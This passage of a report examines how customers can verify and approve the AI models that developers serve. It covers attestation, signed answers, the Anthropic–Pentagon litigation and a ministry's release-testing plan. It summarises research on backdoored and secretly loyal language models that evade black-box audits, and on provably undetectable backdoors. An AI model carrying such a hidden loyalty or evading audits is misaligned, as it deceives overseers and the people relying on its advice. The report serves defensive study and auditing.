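In June 2026 Apple extended PCC to Google's data centres, which use NVIDIA GPUs and Intel processors. Apple's most sensitive cloud requests had previously run only on its own chips in data centres it controlled (InfoQ, 2026). Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes an append-only record of all hardware in this part of the service. For parts that could leak user data if compromised, attestation relies on at least two separate vendors, so a stolen key from one chip maker would not be enough to defeat it. According to Patil and Lagar-Cavilla's *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (2026), Apple and Google also wrote open-source software for the host machines so that outsiders could inspect it.

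Apple said in June that the full set of protections would arrive gradually over the summer. It also said that its devices would trust only software Apple had approved, so the second vendor can confirm what is running but has no say in it. In the example's terms, Apple still holds the only release key, writes the verifier on the user's device and decides when to update both. Apple can make a change without anyone's consent, although the log makes the change visible.

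### Google, Meta and the frontier laboratories

Google's equivalent, Private AI Compute, runs its Gemini models in protected hardware. Help Net Security's *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* (2026) reports that Google has published a tamper-proof record of its server software, an updated technical description and the results of an independent audit. Devices "will be able to verify" the software before they send personal data, but it is unclear from this wording how many already do.

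Google also plans to let the service remember earlier conversations, in encrypted storage that only the user's devices can unlock. This is good for privacy, but it makes answers harder to compare. At present, two users who ask the same question should get similar answers. Once each has a private history, their answers could differ because of those histories, even if the same model produced both.

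Meta has a comparable service for WhatsApp. *private ai clouds are the future of inference*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared Apple, Google and Meta in late 2025 and found that neither Apple nor Meta had fully reproducible builds. Google had then published only an audit summary and no source code. The post also criticizes Meta for leaving out a mandatory part of an internet standard. Apple had addressed the same problem by adding its servers' advertised keys to its log.

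Google seems to be the only frontier laboratory with an attested service for the public. Anthropic's paper on confidential inference distinguishes the model owner, the data owner and the compute provider. Much of the technology protects the two owners from the provider. A laboratory that hosts its own model is both model owner and provider, so the user needs the evidence of which model is running. No launched service seems to give users of Claude or ChatGPT such evidence.

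RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* lists suitable products from AMD, Intel, IBM and Arm, and services from the three largest cloud companies, so a lack of hardware is unlikely to be what stops hosted services from proving which model they run.

### Checking answers against a reference model

An auditor with a trusted copy of the weights can check answers without relying on a chip. The auditor needs the question, the system prompt and the random numbers that the serving code used to pick the words.

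Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 50%, "no" 30% and "perhaps" 20% for the next word in an answer. The serving code draws a number between 0 and 1. It picks "yes" if the number is below 0.5, "no" if it is between 0.5 and 0.8, and "perhaps" otherwise. If it draws 0.62, it picks "no", and an auditor who repeats the calculation should also get "no". If the model had been altered to give "yes" a probability of 65%, the code would have picked "yes".

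Different chips round differently, so the auditor's boundaries may be at 0.501 and 0.801. An honest server and the auditor then disagree only when the draw falls into one of the two tiny gaps between their boundaries, about once in 500 words. The altered model would disagree on at least 15% of words like this one. A few hundred such words are enough to distinguish the altered model from an honest server, though an attacker who needed to change only one word in a long answer might hide the change within the tolerance.

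The developer must not choose the random numbers freely, because if it wanted the word to be "yes", it could claim to have drawn 0.3. The customer can prevent this by supplying the number from which the serving code derives all the others.

Checking an answer takes less computation than writing it, because the auditor already has the whole text and can process it in one pass. A server has to produce it piece by piece. Checking a random 1% of answers should therefore add less than 1% to the computing bill, plus the cost of keeping a second copy of the model ready. If the ministry received 200 altered answers, the chance that the auditor checked at least one of them would be:

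```
1 − 0.99²⁰⁰  =  0.87
```

With only 20 altered answers, the chance would fall to 18%. The ministry can improve on this by picking the answers it finds suspicious.

Somebody has to hold the reference copy, but developers don't give out their best weights. In the example, the escrow agent already has an encrypted copy that three holders can unlock. The agent would also see the ministry's questions, so the ministry might prefer to submit invented ones. These must look like its normal questions, or the developer could recognize them and answer them with the ordinary model.

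People without the weights can only ask the same questions repeatedly and watch for changes in the answers, as Dittmar and colleagues did. This works for a general change, such as a new model under an old name, but is a weak test for a hidden one. If an altered model misbehaves on one question in 10,000, a tester who asks 1,000 random questions has a 9.5% chance of asking one that triggers the misbehavior. Rate limits can make it hard to ask even that many. PCC stopped accepting a credential after about 1,000 requests a day, and a second limit could disable one for a month or two after 400 consecutive requests a day, so the researchers had to collect credentials from several devices.

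### Signed answers

An auditor who finds an altered answer also needs to show that the developer produced it. In *Measuring and signing fairness as performance under multiple stakeholder distributions*, Lopez-Paz, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2022) proposed that providers sign every prediction. They worried that a company accused of an unfair credit decision, for example, would quietly update its model before anyone could test it. In their scheme, the provider hashes the model's weights, derives a key pair from that hash, and signs the hash of each question together with the hash of the prediction.

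They also recognized that a provider can get around this by deriving the keys from one model and making its predictions with another. Their remedy was to have independent researchers, under oath and bound to confidentiality, repeat both the key generation and the predictions.

Sharif's draft format extends the idea to language models. Each signed answer includes the time and hashes of the weights and the question. A separate record links the signing key to a report from the server's hardware. This addresses the flaw if the user checks the report and trusts the hardware. Sharif stated in March 2026 that no production system signed its answers this way. The draft expired on 2 October.

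A signed answer is most useful as proof of what the server sent. In the example, the server signs each answer with a key that its attestation report covers, and the ministry keeps the signature. If an answer looks wrong, the escrow agent can repeat the calculation, and the developer cannot deny having sent the answer.

### Trust in the chip and its surroundings

As with attested builds, anyone with a stolen chip key can forge a report. A false certificate also makes forgery possible because, as another comment on Michael Tsai's blog points out, all attestation depends on someone vouching that a key belongs to a genuine chip. When PCC runs on Apple's own hardware, Apple makes the chip, runs the server, approves the software and supplies the device that checks the report. The Google Cloud version spreads some of this trust among other companies, but Apple, Google, Intel and NVIDIA are all American,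 so one government could issue orders to all four.

Physical access is the more immediate problem for a developer that hosts its own model. Researchers have published attacks on several makers' protected hardware that let someone with physical access to a server read protected memory or obtain keys for forging reports. Apple includes such an attacker in its threat model. It photographs each server's components at high resolution, seals the server with a tamper switch and has an outside observer monitor the checks on arrival. Apple (2026) also commissioned the auditor Ernst & Young to examine its controls over the system that sets up the servers, for the year to April 2026. A developer under pressure could stop taking precautions that only its own staff carry out, so in the example the servers are in a data centre that belongs to neither the developer nor any company in its country.

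Attested software can also have bugs. *Apple Pays Sentry Founder $150,000 for Private Cloud Compute Vulnerability* (Amir, August 2026) reports a flaw that let an attacker write files with the highest level of access. Attestation can correctly show that a server is running a logged release, but this offers little assurance if the release lets an intruder take over. Because Apple publishes the programs and pays people who find such flaws, outsiders have a reason to look for them.

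Running a service this way takes extra computing time, because the hardware has to encrypt data that moves between the main processor and the GPU. Developers also lose some access to their own servers, which probably matters more to many of them. Apple removed remote logins, debugging tools and general-purpose logs from its servers, because engineers could have used any of them to get around the protections. A developer that searches conversations for misuse would have to build the search into the attested program and let outsiders inspect it.

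For now, most people use hosted models through a website or an ordinary programming interface and get no proof of which model is running.

### What the developer could still change

In the example's hosted service, the serving program loads only files listed in a signed manifest and adds the manifest's root hash to the register. The ministry's software checks that this hash is in the witnessed log before it encrypts a question.

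| What the developer changes for the ministry alone | Ordinary hosted service | Hosted service in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, adapter or system prompt | The ministry sees only the answers | The ministry's software sends nothing until the log contains the new manifest |
| The server that receives the question | The ministry sees only the answers | A server without attestation cannot decrypt the question |
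| Which of two logged releases answers | The ministry sees only the answers | The ministry's software names the release it wants and refuses the other |
| Search results and documents that the model reads | The ministry sees only the answers | The signed answer includes a hash of this text, so the ministry can check it later |
| Whether the service works at all | The ministry notices | The ministry notices |

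The fourth row is the least satisfactory because search results change constantly, so no manifest can list them in advance. A developer could leave the model untouched but give it a misleading document, and the answer would pass every check against the reference model. The ministry can use the hash to prove afterwards which text the model was given, but only if the server also sends the ministry that text.

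The serving code could also treat some customers differently, for instance by adding a sentence to the prompt whenever a question is in a certain language. Attestation would not reveal such a rule, so someone has to find it in the source code before the key holders sign.

The ministry's own software is the easiest target. If staff type questions into the developer's website, their browsers download the page's code on each visit, so the developer can send them a version that skips the check and copies the questions elsewhere. The ministry therefore needs to block the website and use a program from another supplier, such as the customers' association that monitors the log.

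## Letting the customer test and approve each new model

A release can be in the log, have every required signature and still be wrong for the ministry. The key holders do not know what the ministry uses the model for, and the witnesses do not judge releases. With customer approval, the ministry makes the final decision on what it runs. The developer hands over a fixed set of files, the ministry or its hosting company tests them, and the old release stays in use until the ministry accepts the new one.

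In the example, the change from release 3 to release 4 goes like this:

1. The developer delivers release 4 and its signed manifest to a test machine with no connection to the ministry's ordinary systems.
2. The ministry's verifier checks the signatures, the files and the log entry.
3. The ministry's staff test release 4 and compare it with release 3.
4. If they accept it, they sign the root hash of its manifest with the ministry's own key.
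5. The working machines load release 4 only after their verifier has found this signature alongside the others.

Any change to the files after the tests voids the approval. How firmly the rule holds depends on who controls the machines.

| Where the model runs | What stops an unapproved replacement |
|---|---|
| The ministry's own machines | The ministry's verifier, which the developer cannot reach |
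| A hosting company's machines | The contract, and the verifier if the ministry controls its settings |
| The developer's machines | The ministry's software, if it checks attested servers, and otherwise only a promise |

Each customer decides only for itself, so its refusal does not delay the release for others. A developer under orders to alter every copy would have to get the altered model past each customer that tests. Small customers will probably approve most releases without testing them, though they could share the testing through their association.

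### Claude in US defence systems

The best public evidence on customer approval comes from Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (Northern District of California, 27 August 2026) sets out the undisputed facts.

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its usage limits and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. These limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see how the Pentagon used the model.

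On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and every other agency. He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, a law on production for national defence, to compel Anthropic to provide its services without the limits. Lin pointed out that Hegseth was threatening to treat the company both as a danger to national security and as essential.

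Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. He made the designation formal on 3 March.

The government's justification was a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic. He wrote that Anthropic could disable the model or alter its behaviour during a military operation if it felt the Pentagon had crossed its limits. He also warned that the model could degrade as Anthropic introduced new data, and might contain hidden biases or backdoors.

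Two Anthropic executives responded in declarations that the company's part ends when it provides the model to the Pentagon or a contractor. They said a deployed model is fixed, so it cannot degrade on its own, and Anthropic cannot access it, alter it or shut it down. To change it, Anthropic must train a new model that completely replaces the old one. The Pentagon and outside cloud companies test each new model before approving it for use. They give it prompts that imitate real work, then compare its behaviour with a baseline and with people's responses. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these tests. Axios' *Anthropic* reports that in an April filing in a parallel case, the company also denied having a "kill switch".

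The government produced no evidence against this account. Michael's declaration of 17 March still warned that Anthropic might shut the model off during an operation, but the one he signed a week later discussed only updates. The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model with opaque workings. Its remaining argument was that a company so hostile in the press might secretly poison its next model before delivery.

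Lin found no articulable basis for that fear. The Pentagon had given Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, while the same usage limits were in force. The day after the designation, Michael told Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. Lin ruled that the government had punished Anthropic for protected speech and had not given it a chance to respond first. She also ruled that the designation was arbitrary and fell outside the statute, which covers sabotage by an "adversary". Anthropic lost its claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers. The Pentagon can still buy from other suppliers.

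### What the record establishes

The order supports some claims about customer approval much better than others.

| Claim | Support in the order |
|---|---|
| Anthropic cannot change or switch off a deployed model | Anthropic's declarations, which the government did not contradict |
| The Pentagon tests and approves each replacement | The same declarations, which the government itself relied on |
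| The tests would reveal a hidden disposition | Anthropic's evidence that the tests were sufficient, which the government left unanswered |
| A technical lock blocks unapproved models | None |

The court accepted the third claim because the other side brought no evidence against it. That is enough for a judgment, but the order describes no test in which the Pentagon's testers had to find a planted flaw. Lin observed that many defence suppliers could try to slip unwanted functions into an update undetected.

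On the fourth claim, Anthropic lacks access because of how the Pentagon and its contractors deploy the model, and their procedures require the approvals. The order mentions no signature that a machine checks before loading the model, so someone at a cloud company might be able to install an untested version, by mistake or under orders. The ministry's verifier in the example would stop that version from loading.

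Customer approval protects the customer from the developer, but not the people the customer may use the model against. In this case, the Pentagon was both the customer and the source of the pressure. It demanded a different contract, and the order records no demand for different weights, but a customer that wants an altered model will approve one.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The Pentagon had also excluded Anthropic under a second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA), and Anthropic challenged that decision in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. At the hearing on 19 May, Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The court upheld the exclusion two to one on 25 September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department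 of War* (2026).

By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the model after deployment. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, says the majority found it sufficient that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates. *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), from the conservative outlet RedState, quotes part of the majority's reasoning, which was that Anthropic manipulates how the product works because it deliberately trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, however noble its intentions.

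Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains how this ruling can be consistent with Lin's. The majority read FASCSA as not requiring a bad motive, but it did not dispute that the law in the California case requires one. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, would have required malicious intent under both laws. The majority also relied on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency. Lin describes what seems to be the same incident, in which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the commercial version of Claude and Anthropic helped fix the problem once it learned of it.

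The majority's point about updates is weak if the Pentagon has to approve each one. Its point about training is stronger, because even with approval the developer still decides what goes into the next model, and a customer that cannot read the weights has to rely on its tests. Still, the refusals in this case were easy to test for, because Anthropic announces them and anyone can trigger one by asking.

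The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems (Associated Press, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). A week later 17 former national security officials supported the request, arguing that the ruling would discourage developers from adopting safeguards (summarised in MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). On 18 November the government opposed a rehearing (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had still not decided on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would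 probably take the case. In California, the government had appealed against Lin's preliminary injunction of March, and both sides agreed to put that appeal on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

### Audits of models with a planted loyalty

Neither court had to decide whether tests can find a disposition that a developer has hidden on purpose. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, studied this using the 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameter versions of Qwen-2.5-Instruct, an openly available model. They gave each version a secret loyalty to one politician. The model encouraged users with extreme views to act on them when doing so would help the politician. With everyone else it behaved like an ordinary assistant.

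The loyalty appeared in about 70% of conversations that met the condition, at most 2.5% of similar conversations that did not, and at most 1% of those about a different politician. On ordinary questions, the altered models' answers were statistically almost the same as the originals'.

Lamerton and Roger then audited the models only by questioning them, without examining the weights. They used five techniques, such as asking the model directly about its loyalties or writing the start of its answer for it. They collected 30 answers per technique for each model at each level of knowledge.

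| What the auditor knows | Answers that revealed the loyalty |
|---|---|
| Models can have hidden aims | None |
| Models can have secret loyalties | None |
| Also the situation that triggers this one | None |
| Also whom it serves, but not the trigger | 0 to 17%, depending on the model and technique |

The first three rows cover 1,350 answers from the three models. An automated auditor, which holds whole conversations with the model, did no better at these levels. When it knew both the politician and the trigger, it elicited the behaviour in 40 to 50% of audits. But the smallest model also gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of audits before anyone had altered it, so such an answer is weak evidence by itself that a model has been altered.

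Checking the training data worked better than questioning the model. Another AI model read 100 random conversations from each set of training data and rated how worrying each one was. It found poisoned examples even when they were a small share of the data, though with more false alarms. The ministry does not have the developer's training data, so it has to rely on the outside holders' report for this check.

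The percentages in the last row of the table are per answer, so repetition helps. If naming the right politician exposes the loyalty in one answer out of ten, the chance that 30 answers expose it at least once is:

```
1 − 0.9³⁰  =  0.96
```

The ministry does not know whom a hidden loyalty would serve, but it can list the likely candidates, such as the developer's owner, governments, parties and large suppliers. If it collects 30 answers about each of 50 candidates, one person could read all 1,500 in two weeks at three minutes each.

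That estimate is probably too hopeful, because answers to repeated prompts are not independent. Lamerton and Roger also made three models with a smaller share of poisoned examples in the training data. For two of these, the best technique exposed the loyalty in one answer out of 30, which lowers the chance of detecting it to 64%. No technique exposed it in the third. The loyalty in the study was also blatant, since it involved encouraging violence. A model that slightly favoured one supplier in its purchasing advice would be much harder to catch.

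Auditors who have the weights can also use tools that analyse a model's internal calculations. Lamerton and Roger cite an experiment by Marks and colleagues in which such tools recovered hidden objectives, while direct questioning never did under realistic conditions. They also cite evidence that simple detectors of this type can recognise some backdoored models, though nobody yet knows whether the detectors work on models trained to evade them. The ministry can hire someone to apply these tools if it runs the model on its own machines, but if it uses the hosted service, only the escrow agent and the key holders can arrange this.

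### A proof about undetectable backdoors

Better tests cannot catch every backdoor. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that some backdoors escape every test that finishes in a practical amount of time. Their two main results differ in how much the tester can see.

| What the tester has | Which models the proof covers | What the proof assumes |
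|---|---|---|
| Answers from the clean model and the altered one | Any model that sorts inputs into classes | Nobody can forge a digital signature |
| All the weights and the training data | Two simple types, both much simpler than a language model | Certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe |

The first result implies that a tester could not find the backdoor by comparing the altered model's outputs with the clean model's, because finding even one input on which they differ would be as hard as forging a digital signature. The result does not apply to a tester who inspects the weights, where the backdoor may be visible.

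The second result covers inspection too, but its scope is narrow and excludes large language models trained in the usual way. For one of the two types, the trainer follows the declared procedure on the declared data and cheats only in choosing the random numbers. The outside holders in the example could prevent that by supplying the seed themselves.

Both results show that such backdoors can exist, but not that they are common. To trigger one, someone who knows a secret must give the model specially prepared input. The ministry can make this harder by limiting who may send text to the model, although outside documents and search results will still reach it. A secret loyalty of the kind Lamerton and Roger studied needs no such person, because an ordinary user can trigger it without knowing it exists.

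### A test plan for the ministry

The ministry's tests should therefore aim to catch ordinary faults reliably and make a hidden loyalty harder to maintain. The ministry can run these tests in about a month.

| Days | Test | Reason to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Check the signatures, the log entry, the holders' report on training and the escrow agent's comparison | Something is missing or contradicts the stated change |
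| 2 to 5 | Give both releases 3,000 tasks from the ministry's past work | Release 4 does worse, or its answers change mostly on one subject |
| 2 to 15 | Question both releases about the 50 candidates, and repeat other questions with the names swapped | Release 4 favours someone whom release 3 did not |
| 16 to 25 | Run both releases on real questions, but show staff only the answers from release 3 | Nobody can explain a difference that matters |
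| 26 to 30 | Let 5% of staff use release 4 | Staff report serious faults |

The 3,000 tasks should be a random sample. If one task in 1,000 produced a harmful answer, the chance of seeing none in 3,000 would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. A clean result therefore makes a higher rate unlikely for work of this kind, but it is not evidence about situations missing from the sample.

Comparing the two releases on the same tasks is more sensitive than comparing their total scores. Suppose graders who don't know which release wrote which answer reach these results:

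```
both acceptable             2,700
only release 3 acceptable      90
only release 4 acceptable      60
neither acceptable            150
```

Release 3 scores 93% and release 4 scores 92%. They disagree on 150 tasks, and release 4 does worse on 90 of them and better on 60. If the releases were equally good, those tasks should split about evenly, and a split this uneven would happen by chance less than one time in 50. The graders should then look for what the 90 tasks that got worse have in common.

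The ministry can test for favouritism by asking the model to assess two bids, then swapping the companies' names and asking again. Lamerton and Roger used a similar check on their 7-billion-parameter model. With full knowledge of the loyalty, they drew out the behaviour in 18% of answers about the politician the model was loyal to and in 4 to 8% of answers about four others. The ministry can also run the same questions on release 3 to see how much of any bias was already there.

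The ministry should write its own questions and keep them from the developer, who could otherwise train release 4 to pass them. It should also run some tests with the machine's clock set several months ahead, in case the model behaves differently after a certain date. An outside firm should ask the model about candidates, because the ministry's own staff may not want to ask whether it favours their minister.

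### Who may refuse

Three people in the ministry have to sign an approval: the head of testing, the security officer and someone from the department that uses the model most. Any one of them can refuse, because a refusal only leaves release 3 in place. Each has a deputy who can sign when they are on holiday. None of them should report to the official who bought the system, and the minister cannot sign for them. The developer may answer questions about the results but has no vote.

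A customer that refuses a model sends a written reason to the developer, the key holders and the customers' association. If several customers find the same odd behaviour, they can compare findings before the developer has explained it to each of them separately. The written reason should leave out the private test questions.

A month is too long to wait for an urgent fix, so when the ministry approves a release, it also tests the fallback that the key holders have signed in advance. If an unforeseen flaw appears, the ministry can stop using the model for the affected work while it runs a shorter set of tests. The developer should not be able to skip the tests by declaring an emergency.

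A developer that cannot replace the old release can still try to force the change by ending support for it. If each release is supported for only a month, the ministry is always testing and never has a real choice. The contract should therefore keep each approved release available for at least a year, with security fixes to the serving code. The ministry would probably have to pay the developer for maintaining several releases at once, but it could save effort by testing only every third release.

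### How to return to the old version

Some faults will appear only after approval, so the ministry needs a way to return quickly to release 3. It stores every file of that release, and a compatible driver, on a machine that the developer cannot reach. If the ministry uses the hosted service, the contract must require the developer to keep release 3 ready on attested servers.

The verifier normally rejects older releases, so going back to release 3 needs an exception. When the ministry approves release 4, its three approvers also sign a permission that identifies release 3 by its root hash and expires after 90 days. They can renew it unless someone has found a serious flaw in release 3. The verifier accepts no other old release.

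Approving a new release takes three signatures. Either the security officer or the deputy can order a return to an earlier model without anyone else's approval, because the ministry has already tested that model. The ministry should decide in advance what would justify a return, such as one confirmed case of altered advice or twice the usual number of complaints in a day. Staff should practise the switch every three months, because a copy left unused for a year may fail to start.

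The alternative to going back to an earlier model is to change supplier, which takes far longer. In March, the Pentagon gave its departments 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

After going back to release 3, the ministry still has to find the decisions that relied on release 4's answers, starting with those on the subject where the fault appeared, and put the same questions to release 3. It can do this only if it has kept the questions, the signed answers and a record of which release produced each answer.

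## Testing the design against an order to ship an altered model

A government order is the hardest test of the example design. Suppose the developer's own government wants to spy on the ministry, which belongs to another country, and orders the developer to ship an altered model. The developer obeys, and so does the one key holder it employs. The other four holders, the escrow agents and the data centre are abroad.

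### Five orders to the developer

| Order | What blocks it | What only exposes it | What does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send an altered model to the ministry alone | Outside holders who refuse to sign, and the ministry if its tests find the change | The public log and the escrow agent's comparison | The developer's own signature |
| Send an altered model to every customer | Outside holders, if the training checks alert them, and each customer whose tests find the change | The escrow agent's comparison and users' complaints | The witnesses, because the log entry looks ordinary |
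| Hand over the keys, or sign with them | The threshold, because two outside signatures are still missing | The log, once someone tries to use the keys | Hardware that prevents copying, because the developer can still sign |
| Remove the control from the next version | The verifier and root keys, but only on machines that already have them | The missing signatures | Every control, for new customers who never install the verifier |
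| Keep silent | Nothing | Log entries, missing reports and the outside holders' refusals | Signatures, rebuilds and attestation |

An order to alter only the ministry's model should fail at the signing stage. The government can compel the developer and one holder to sign, so it needs two of the four foreign holders. Under the invented figures for 3-of-5 signing, its chance of getting them is about 5%. Deceiving the holders is more likely to work, for instance by training the model on harmful documents and recording them accurately. If the outside data filter misses the documents, the holders will probably sign, leaving only the ministry's own tests to catch the change. Misleading search results in the hosted service would also get through, though the ministry could prove it afterwards.

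Deception is easier in a general release than in a release for one ministry, because the developer doesn't have to explain why that ministry needs its own weights. A crude alteration, such as a refusal to discuss a scandal, would probably not last long, but a backdoor might.

Ford points out that special hardware may stop a government from copying a signing key, but the government can still order the company to sign with the key and keep this secret. In the example, whether the government orders the developer to hand over its key or to sign with it, it gets only what the developer and its one employed holder have. That isn't enough to ship a model, change the root keys or open the escrow deposit.

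The design is weakest against an order to leave it out of the next version. The developer can stop asking the outside holders for signatures and sell its next model with its own verifier. The ministry would notice, because its verifier would reject that model, and it could keep using its approved release for the year the contract guarantees. After that, it would have to accept a model without the protection or find another supplier.

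The controls can't force the developer to disclose the order, but they make its silence less useful, because people outside the country publish the log, compare the files and decide whether to sign. If the government orders an altered model and keeps it in reserve, however, outsiders have nothing to detect.

### The head of the company acting alone

A company head who wants to alter the model has the same two signatures but far less power over everyone else. The head can dismiss an employee who holds a key, but needs four root signatures to appoint a replacement keyholder. Foreign keyholders can legally refuse, and employees who object can go to the board, the police or the press, though they may lose their jobs.

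The head can still remove the control from the next version, perhaps by calling it too slow or expensive. The design works better against the head than against a government on the first three orders in the table, because the head cannot ask foreign authorities for help, but it works no better on the fourth.

### Apple and the FBI

The best-documented order to make and sign altered software is the one Apple received in February 2016. Two months earlier, a couple had shot dead 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The FBI had a warrant to search an iPhone that one of the killers had used for work, and the county that owned the phone consented. But the phone had a passcode, and its software could erase the data after ten wrong attempts.

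On 16 February Magistrate Judge Sheri Pym signed the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Order Compelling Apple, Inc. to Assist Agents in Search* (2016). It required Apple's help with three things:

- bypassing or disabling the automatic erasure
- letting the FBI submit passcodes electronically instead of by hand
- removing any delay that the software added between attempts

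The order suggested that Apple supply a signed software file that would run in the phone's temporary memory and leave its stored system unchanged. Apple would include the phone's unique identifier in the file so that it worked on no other device. Apple could keep the phone on its premises and give the FBI remote access. In this report's terms, the FBI wanted a targeted release with a single recipient.

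The FBI needed Apple because iPhones run only software that Apple has signed. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Government's Reply in Support of Motion to Compel* (2016) argued that Apple's exclusive control over signing kept the company closely connected to its phones after selling them and made its help necessary. Holding the only signing key therefore made Apple able to comply and also strengthened the case for ordering it to.

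Apple estimated that the work would take six to ten employees two to four weeks. The Justice Department replied that Apple had more than 100,000 employees, and offered to pay its reasonable costs.

The government relied on the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets federal courts issue orders they need to exercise their existing powers. In 1977 the Supreme Court used it to make the New York Telephone Company help the FBI record the numbers that suspects dialled. Under that ruling, courts consider how close the company is to the matter, how heavy the burden is and how necessary its help is. The Justice Department also cited a 1980 appeals court ruling that upheld an order requiring a telephone company to program twelve computers to trace calls.

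Apple (2016) replied that the programming in that case meant a technician typing at a terminal, which took less than a minute in a similar case. The telephone companies already used these tracing functions, whereas Apple would have to design, write and test a new operating system. Apple argued that Congress had declined to require such software, and that a 1994 law on wiretaps barred agencies from dictating the design of services like its own. The Justice Department disputed that this law covered Apple's phone software. EPIC, a privacy group that supported Apple in the case, notes that Apple also invoked the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

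The two sides disagreed about whether anyone could reuse the software. Apple's engineer said that adapting it to another phone of the same model would take minutes. The Justice Department replied that a modified copy would not run without a new signature from Apple. Both points seem right. A thief with the file could not have used it on another phone, but a court could have ordered Apple to sign it again. James Comey, the FBI's director, told Congress that he would "of course" return to the courts in future cases. In its motion, whose introduction appears in *READ FULL-TEXT Apple Inc Motion To Vacate* (2016), Apple wrote that Manhattan's district attorney had 155 to 160 devices he wanted to open.

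In a footnote, the Justice Department suggested that Apple could, if it preferred, hand over its source code and signing key and let the FBI do the work instead. The department cited a ruling that upheld penalties against a company for failing to provide investigators with assistance, including its private encryption key. Elsewhere in the brief, the department called Apple's code and signature "the keys to the kingdom" and said it had not requested them. Apple described the security implications of the threat in the footnote as catastrophic.

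### The New York ruling and the end of the case

On 29 February a magistrate judge in New York ruled the other way in a similar dispute. *In re Order Requiring Apple, Inc* (Orenstein, 2016) held that the government had not shown that the All Writs Act permitted an order requiring Apple to bypass the passcode on a phone seized in a drug investigation. The phone ran older software, so Apple could have extracted the data without writing a new system. Having refused even that, the judge would presumably have refused the California request too.

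*NY Magistrate Rejects DOJ Request to Compel Apple to Extract iPhone Data* (2016), by ZwillGen, a law firm that acted for Apple, explains that Orenstein thought the Act did not let a court force Apple to work for the government. He also found the burden unreasonable, partly because of the harm to Apple's reputation. An analysis on the legal website Just Security calls two of his other arguments suspect. The ruling did not bind other courts. The government asked a district judge to overturn it, but withdrew the request in April after someone supplied the passcode.

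The California case ended without a ruling on the law. Pym was due to hear it on 22 March. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re Search of an Apple iPhone* reports that the government asked for a delay the day before, because an "outside party" might be able to open the phone. A week later the government said it had the data. The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Order Vacating February 16, 2016 Order* (2016) cancelled Pym's earlier order and denied both sides' motions as moot. No appeals court decided whether the Act allows a court to make a company write and sign software that weakens its own product.

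If iPhones had also required signatures from three outside holders, Apple could not have complied alone. The government's arguments about Apple's closeness to the case and the necessity of its help would have been weaker, though a judge could still have ordered Apple to contribute its own signature. The outside holders would not have kept the FBI out of this phone, however, because someone who has the machine can attack it directly, and the method that finally worked did not need Apple's signature.

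An AI developer would also find it harder than Apple did to argue that complying would be a heavy burden, because editing a system prompt takes minutes and developers fine-tune models as part of their normal work. But an order under the All Writs Act has to support a power the court already has, such as enforcing a search warrant. Altering a foreign ministry's model would need some other legal basis.

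### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 gives the US government more direct power over what companies make. For example, it lets the president require companies to put defence contracts ahead of other customers. An Associated Press explainer published during the Pentagon's threats to Anthropic lists past uses of the act, including for medical supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic, baby formula in 2022 and energy supplies for California.

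These orders set how much of a product companies supplied and who got it first. Joel Dodge, a lawyer at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, told the Associated Press that no government had used the Act to compel a company to make a product it considered unsafe or to dictate its terms of service. A company can object that it does not already make the requested product, or that the terms are unreasonable. If the government tried to overrule the objection, a court would probably have to decide.

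A commentary on the legal website Mondaq makes the same distinction between supplying a product and altering it. Developers create many of a model's limits through training, so removing them produces a different system whose behaviour is harder to predict. This argument is weaker for limits set by a system prompt or a separate filter than for limits trained into the weights. It is also weaker if the developer already sells a less restricted version, such as the one Anthropic had for national security customers.

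In the example, the Act would best support an order for the developer's ordinary model. An order to train a new model with fewer limits would be more doubtful, and the Act seems a poor basis for secretly sending an altered model to another country's ministry. Most of the Act's powers lapse unless Congress renews them. When the Pentagon made its threats, they were due to expire on 30 September 2026, so an order after that date would depend on a renewal.

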